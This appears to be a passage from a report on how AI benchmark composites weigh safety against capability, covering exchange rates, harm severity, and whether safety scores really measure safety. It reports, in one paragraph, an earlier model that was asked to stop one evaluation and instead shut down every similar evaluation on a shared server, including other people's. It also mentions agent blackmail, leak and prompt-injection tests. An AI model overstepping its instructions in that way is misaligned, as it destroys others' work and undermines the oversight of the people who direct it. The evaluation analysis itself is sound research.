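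A distribution is fat-tailed when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argues that climate damage has such a distribution because nobody knows the structure of the climate system well enough to rule out extreme outcomes. Learning from data does not remove the problem, because there is little data on disasters outside past experience. Weitzman concluded that the fat tail could easily matter more to climate policy than the discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

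Weitzman also proved what he called the dismal theorem. In his model, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. If ruinous outcomes are likely enough, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more consumption for the future is infinite, so no finite price for reducing the risk is high enough. To get a finite answer, he capped the possible loss with a parameter similar to the VSL, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then rises without limit as the cap does.

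Jones's models avoid this because extinction has a utility of zero, which makes it a large but finite loss. The two approaches therefore make different assumptions about both how bad the worst outcome is and how likely it is. Data on climate or AI can't settle how bad it is, because that is partly a judgement about what humanity's survival is worth.

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including fat tails and strong risk aversion. Weitzman later described the infinite result as an extreme case that is not believable in practice. If asteroids and climate change both had an infinite expected loss, a government could not use the calculation to divide its budget between them, and any reduction in either risk would justify any sacrifice, as under full lexical priority.

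## From benchmark points to harm in use: checking and setting a rate

To compare the value a composite score gives to test points with the value regulators give to harms people may suffer, an auditor has to convert the points into events in use. This requires knowing how often the tested situation comes up, how often a failure there leads to real harm, and what a completed task is worth. Published benchmarks rarely include this information.

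### An audit, step by step

Suppose an agent's score is V = 0.5C + 0.5S, where C is the percentage of tasks it completes and S is the percentage of the same tasks in which it does no harm. Suppose also that users value a completed task at $5.

1. Find the exchange rate at the scores of the systems under comparison. Here it is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for every system.
2. Turn points into test events. In a test of 100 tasks, one point of C is one completed task and one point of S is one harmful episode.
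3. Turn test events into events in use. The safety test covers ordinary tasks, so each safety point also means one fewer harmful episode per 100 tasks in use.
4. Put a value on the capability given up. One point of C is one completed task per 100, or $5.
5. Divide the value given up by the number of harmful episodes avoided. The formula prices a harmful episode at $5.

That might be about right if the agent sends a duplicate email, but it is far too low if the agent pays the wrong supplier.

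Now suppose S comes from a separate test made up entirely of adversarial requests, meant to make the agent misbehave, and that only 1 request in 10,000 in use is adversarial. Over a million tasks, one point of C is still 10,000 completed tasks, worth $50,000. But only 100 of the requests are adversarial, so one point of S is a single harmful episode, which the same equal weights now price at $50,000.

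In general, if R is the exchange rate, v the value of a completed task and e the number of tested situations per task in use, then

price of a harmful episode = R × v ÷ e.

An evaluator who already has an estimate D of the harm can solve for the rate, R = D × e ÷ v, and the weight on safety, R ÷ (1 + R). For a harm of $500, the rate should be 100 if the safety test covers ordinary tasks and 0.01 if it covers only the adversarial requests. The table gives the weight on safety for several harms. The last harm is the US health department's value for preventing one expected death.

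| Harm per episode | Tested situation arises in every task | 1 task in 100 | 1 task in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| $500 | 99.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| $50,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 50% |
| $14.1 million | over 99.999% | 99.996% | 99.6% |

So a $500 harm calls for a safety weight of 99% with one safety test and 1% with the other. Nobody can tell whether equal weights are too strict or too lenient on a system without knowing what the safety test contains.

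Exposure is usually the least certain input. If it lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, equal weights imply a price of $5,000 to $500,000 per harmful episode. Even with that uncertainty, they overprice a $500 harm and underprice a $5 million one. If other safeguards stop nine in ten failures before anyone gets hurt, the implied price per actual harm is ten times as high.

Attackers also try again. An agent that fails 1% of adversarial requests has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and word of a weakness may attract more attempts. The exposure measured for a robust agent could therefore greatly understate the exposure of a weak one.

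### Pass rates near 100%

Pass rates make large safety gains look small. If an agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its pass rate rises from 99.0% to 99.9%, and a loss of 0.9 capability points cancels the gain in an equally weighted composite. Over a million ordinary tasks, the same improvement cuts harmful episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. For this reason, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times.

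The error is in the exchange rate between safety and capability, not in the scale. A fall from 50.0% to 49.1% also raises the pass rate by 0.9 points and prevents 9,000 episodes, so the two improvements deserve equal credit if all the episodes are equally bad. At $500 per harm and $5 per task, each improvement is worth 90 capability points.

Scoring the logarithm of the failure rate would overcorrect, because it rewards every tenfold cut equally, however few failures it prevents. A better remedy is to keep the linear score, correct the weight, and report failures per 10,000 tasks beside it.

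Small tests cannot support such a figure, just as they cannot support a minimum bar. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes every case in a 100-case test 37% of the time.

### When a failure does more damage

So far every harmful episode has counted the same. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of why that can fail. Software that summarises a patient's record before surgery might leave out a drug the patient once took. If the drug was bleomycin, a chemotherapy agent, the high oxygen levels routinely given under anaesthetic can cause severe and often fatal lung damage, even years after the treatment. Leaving out another drug might not matter, yet a count of omissions treats the two errors alike.

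Some evaluators grade severity. Yuan and colleagues rated responses from OpenAI's models on a four-level scale that combines how bad the worst outcome would be with how likely it is. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' actions under attack. One defence reduced the measured attack success rate to zero, but in one episode (2% of the total) the agent still took a serious action by another route, which a pass rate would have missed.

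As models become more capable, their remaining failures may become more severe. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was its best-aligned to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of its models to date. The card compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs.

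For example, when a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic found that this model's reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

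A composite of capability and safety rates would have ranked Mythos Preview above its predecessor under any positive weights. Anthropic bases its view of the risk on a few dozen significant incidents and its staff's judgement, so that view shows that rates and risk can move in opposite directions but doesn't measure how fast severity grows.

Other evidence is mixed. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks, while each of the four most capable models did damage on only one. The paper warns that these models differ in more than capability. The count also measures only how many tasks went wrong, not how badly, so it could fall while the worst outcome got worse. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) found no simple relationship between capability and safety. One of the two versions of a large Qwen model it tested was robustly safe. The other was highly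 capable, but its safety broke down under pressure, and the paper considers this type of model the most dangerous.

Since R = D × e ÷ v, the rate has to rise when the damage from a failure grows faster than the value of a task. Suppose a new agent fails half as often as the old one, 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, but each failure costs $2,000 instead of $500. Its safety score goes up by half a point, but the expected harm per task doubles from $5 to $10. If the value of a task has also doubled, from $5 to $10, the correct rate rises from 100 to 200, but it stays at 100 if tasks are now worth $20.

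The product C × S would not follow this pattern, because its rate also falls as safety improves. It may be better to tie the rate to what an agent is allowed to do than to its capability score. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, argues that the same tendency to misbehave will have much worse consequences as companies give agents more money and control over critical infrastructure. The same model would then have a higher rate when it can delete databases than when it drafts emails.

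### Whether the safety score measures safety

All these calculations assume that S measures how often a system does harm. Wang and colleagues, whose audit produced the R-Judge figures given earlier, also tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another. They compared R-Judge with InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in what an agent reads, and AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. The three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025 differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and the second-worst on InjecAgent.

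R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a safety trade-off found in a handful of models may well be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer service tasks, +0.08 with safety against jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the two safety correlations moved to +0.34 and −0.16, but there were too few models to establish that either had really changed. Capability therefore predicted safety poorly here, and the more capable models may even have been more prone to blackmail and leaks.

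*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on twelve newer models and four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance, partly because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo results also need checking. GPT-5.4 resisted practically none of AgentDojo's 250 attacks but all 50 in InjecAgent, though both benchmarks hide instructions in an agent's data, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* recorded no successful attacks on the same model. If the AgentDojo column were the wrong way round, the published figures would show moderate agreement.

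*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already examined the worry that safety scores might really measure capability. It used the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests to find the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. It then correlated the models' positions on that dimension with their scores on various safety benchmarks.

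| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. The models they tested are now old, but the method works on any set of scores.

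If S partly measures C, the weights misstate the trade. Suppose S is an equal mix of capability and T, the part of safety that is separate from it, so S = 0.5C + 0.5T. A composite with equal weights is then

V = 0.5C + 0.5S = 0.75C + 0.25T.

The formula appears to value safety and capability equally, but a point of T is worth only a third of a point of capability.

Some tests err the other way. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. An incompetent agent therefore earns safety points that it would lose if it became more capable.

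A safety score that correlates highly with capability is not necessarily redundant, since more capable systems may really do less harm. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of misbehaviour by agents, the misalignment rate fell from 18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 14.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and 12.5% for the full model. *HEARSAYBENCH* found almost no such effect. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score but was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

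Safety and helpfulness are most strongly linked in a test where the failure is missing a risk. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations that turn risky along the way. In one, a user cuts raw chicken and later wants to prepare tomatoes on the same board. Claude Opus 5.5, which also served as the judge, was safe in 92.7% of conversations and helpful in 94.5%. A small Qwen model scored 2.9% and 3.9%, and across the other models the two scores rose almost together.

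Giving separate credit for safety is reasonable in DailySafe, even though safety tracks capability, because bad kitchen advice can make people ill. A wrong answer on ETHICS hurts nobody, so the score is useful only as a predictor of behaviour. If capability predicts that behaviour just as well, the safety weight on ETHICS amounts to extra weight on capability. Li and colleagues recommend comparing safety among systems that perform ordinary tasks equally well, which separates safety from capability more directly.

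### Asking people for a rate

An evaluator who can estimate the harm in money can set the rate with the audit formula. Otherwise, the evaluator has to ask people what trades between safety and capability they would accept. Asking them how important safety is will not produce a rate, because weights depend on the range of each measure as well as its importance. Parnell and Trainor (2009) make this point and note that many analysts consider only importance.

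In swing weighting, people consider the range directly. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls it the critical element of this kind of analysis. Suppose the available agents complete 60% to 90% of tasks and do harm in 1% to 10%.

1. The respondent imagines an agent that is worst on both measures.
2. They choose which measure they would rather move from worst to best, 9 fewer harmful episodes per 100 tasks or 30 more completed tasks. They choose safety, and that swing gets 100 points.
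3. They rate the other swing relative to it, say at 60.
4. A safety point is worth 100 ÷ 9 and a capability point 60 ÷ 30, so the rate is about 5.6.

If every agent later has a harm rate between 1% and 3%, the safety swing covers only 2 percentage points, and the same person should give it about 22 instead of 100. An analyst who reuses the old answer would get an exchange rate of 25.

The audit can then test the answers. At $5 per task, a rate of 5.6 on ordinary tasks implies that a harmful episode costs $28. A respondent who also says that such an episode would cost their company $500 has given inconsistent answers and should reconsider both.

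*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a case study with 11 stakeholders, used swing weighting in individual interviews and tested whether the stakeholders accepted the conditions under which scores can be added. One condition is that a safety gain is worth the same to them at every level of capability. People have good reason to reject this condition if failures become more damaging as agents become more capable.

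People often find it easier to choose between two models than to state a rate. Someone who prefers a model with C = 80 and S = 90 to one with C = 90 and S = 85 has a rate above 2. If they also prefer the model with C = 90 and S = 85 to one with C = 72 and S = 88, their rate is below 6. Knowing that their rate is between 2 and 6 is enough to tell which of two models they would prefer whenever the rate at which the models would tie is outside that range.

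*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied this method to 80 human evaluators, using between one and eight choices from each. It also detects people whose choices no weighted sum could reproduce. On another dataset, the paper compared its verdicts with people's actual preferences. The verdicts were wrong 0.9% of the time when one option was at least as good on every measure, and 3.9% of the time in a further set of cases that this comparison could not settle. Weights inferred from a few choices therefore need checking against further choices.

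Larger surveys use choice experiments. Respondents choose between options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer the weights from many choices. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to compare how people rank ethical principles for AI, on the grounds that the method suits trade-offs between competing features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people about AI regulation. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its stated objective was safety. The effect ranged from about 1 to 22 points across countries.

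These results show that people disagree, but they do not give an exchange rate because the survey did not quantify "safety". A usable experiment would ask people to choose between options with specific harm rates and completion rates. If one fewer harmful episode per 100 tasks adds 0.30 to an option's estimated appeal, and one more completed task per 100 adds 0.05, the exchange rate is six completed tasks per harmful episode avoided.

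*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes building such survey results into benchmarks. Each group's answers become weights on the metrics, and an ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which developers set all the weights. The proposal has not been tested on data, and its measure of how much a group cares about a metric needs to be changed. The measure adds up the values the group attaches to the metric's levels, but under a common convention those values always sum to zero. For example, harm rates of 10%, 5% and 1% might get values of −1, 0 and +1, and the metric would then get no more weight than one nobody cares about. The difference in value per percentage point of harm would work better. The framework also leaves open how much each group should count.

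AI models can play the stakeholders instead, but the resulting weights need an audit before anyone relies on them, according to *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests this approach on hospital scheduling, where the weights cover waiting time, workload and cost. In most cases, allowing for uncertainty in the simulated preferences led to a different decision from using their average.

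*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which scores financial work on seven dimensions, lists several methods for setting weights. Some derive the weights from the pattern of scores. Like Dynascore, these methods measure how models differ, not how serious a harm is. The method it calls most rigorous infers the weights from which outputs real reviewers accept. These weights reflect actual decisions, but only those of the reviewers, and a client or bystander might have rejected work that a busy reviewer accepted.

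### Leaderboards for users who disagree

Averaging everyone's weights can leave a large minority with nothing it wants. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example with six models, a to f, in which 60% of users rank the models alphabetically and 40% rank them in reverse. LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, fits a single quality score to each model, and this method would rank them alphabetically. Anyone who tries only the top three will find a, b and c, the three models that 40% of users like least.

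Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability, which requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model in it. The alphabetical top three fail because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the 33% limit. A list of a, b and f passes. In simulations based on LMArena data, the standard ranking broke the condition, while their method came much closer to meeting it.

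Their proven guarantee is far weaker than the condition. For a set of k models, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16/k, which exceeds 100% for a top ten and so rules out nothing. The case for the method therefore rests on the simulations. A more basic limit for safety is that only users vote. If 40% of users want a model that helps them harass other people, local stability would move that model up the list, and the people they harass would have no say. Models would therefore have to meet a minimum safety standard before being ranked this way.

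### Publishing tie points or a frontier

An evaluator can avoid choosing a rate by printing the weight at which two models change places. If ΔC is one model's lead on capability and ΔS the other's lead on safety, they tie when the weight on safety is

ΔC ÷ (ΔC + ΔS).

Models A (C = 80, S = 90) and B (C = 90, S = 85) tie when safety's weight is 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds. A scores higher for readers who give safety more weight than that. The audit expresses the tie point in dollars. If a completed task is worth $5 and the safety test covers ordinary tasks, A is the better choice when a harmful episode costs more than $10. If the test covers requests that make up only 1 in 10,000, that threshold rises to $100,000. Most buyers could estimate the cost of a harmful episode more easily than they could choose a weight.

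Tie points should come with a margin of error. If each safety score comes from 400 independent cases, A's lead of 5 points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 9.6. That range puts the tie point anywhere between 51% and 96%, even if the capability scores are exact.

The choice of weight often has little effect on how models rank. The 16 models in DailySafe form 120 pairs, and in 118 of them one model's average score is at least as high on both measures, so no choice of weights can reverse the order. The two exceptions both involve Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ties with Gemini 3.8 Flash at a safety weight of about 83% and with GPT-5.6 Sol at about 17%. A composite would therefore have added very little to the two rates that Deng and colleagues published side by side.

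Publishing only the Pareto frontier has the same advantage, since nobody has to agree on a rate before discarding the models that another one beats. This works well with two measures but discards few models when there are many. If 20 models had unrelated scores, about 4 would be on the frontier with two measures and about 14 with five. The frontier can also include useless or dangerous systems. A chatbot that refuses everything stays on the frontier if no other model is perfectly safe, and the most capable model stays on it no matter how much harm it does.

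Most agent-safety benchmarks don't report a composite score, but few provide the information a reader would need to replace one. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measured only safety, 12 reported safety and usefulness separately, and 3 combined them. Only 2 weighted harms by severity. Li and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks report a joint measure, the rate of needless refusals, severity-weighted harm and confidence intervals.

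If a report leaves out a composite, readers may make their own. A buyer who sees two columns may average them, which sets the exchange rate at 1, or sort by capability alone, which sets it at zero. Developers who train a model on both goals need either a rate or a limit on harm. For comparing finished models, the component scores, the frontier and the tie points between close competitors give a buyer most of the information a composite would. If the evaluator wants a headline number anyway, it should apply to a named use and appear beside the assumed value of a task, the exposure and the resulting value of avoiding a harmful episode.
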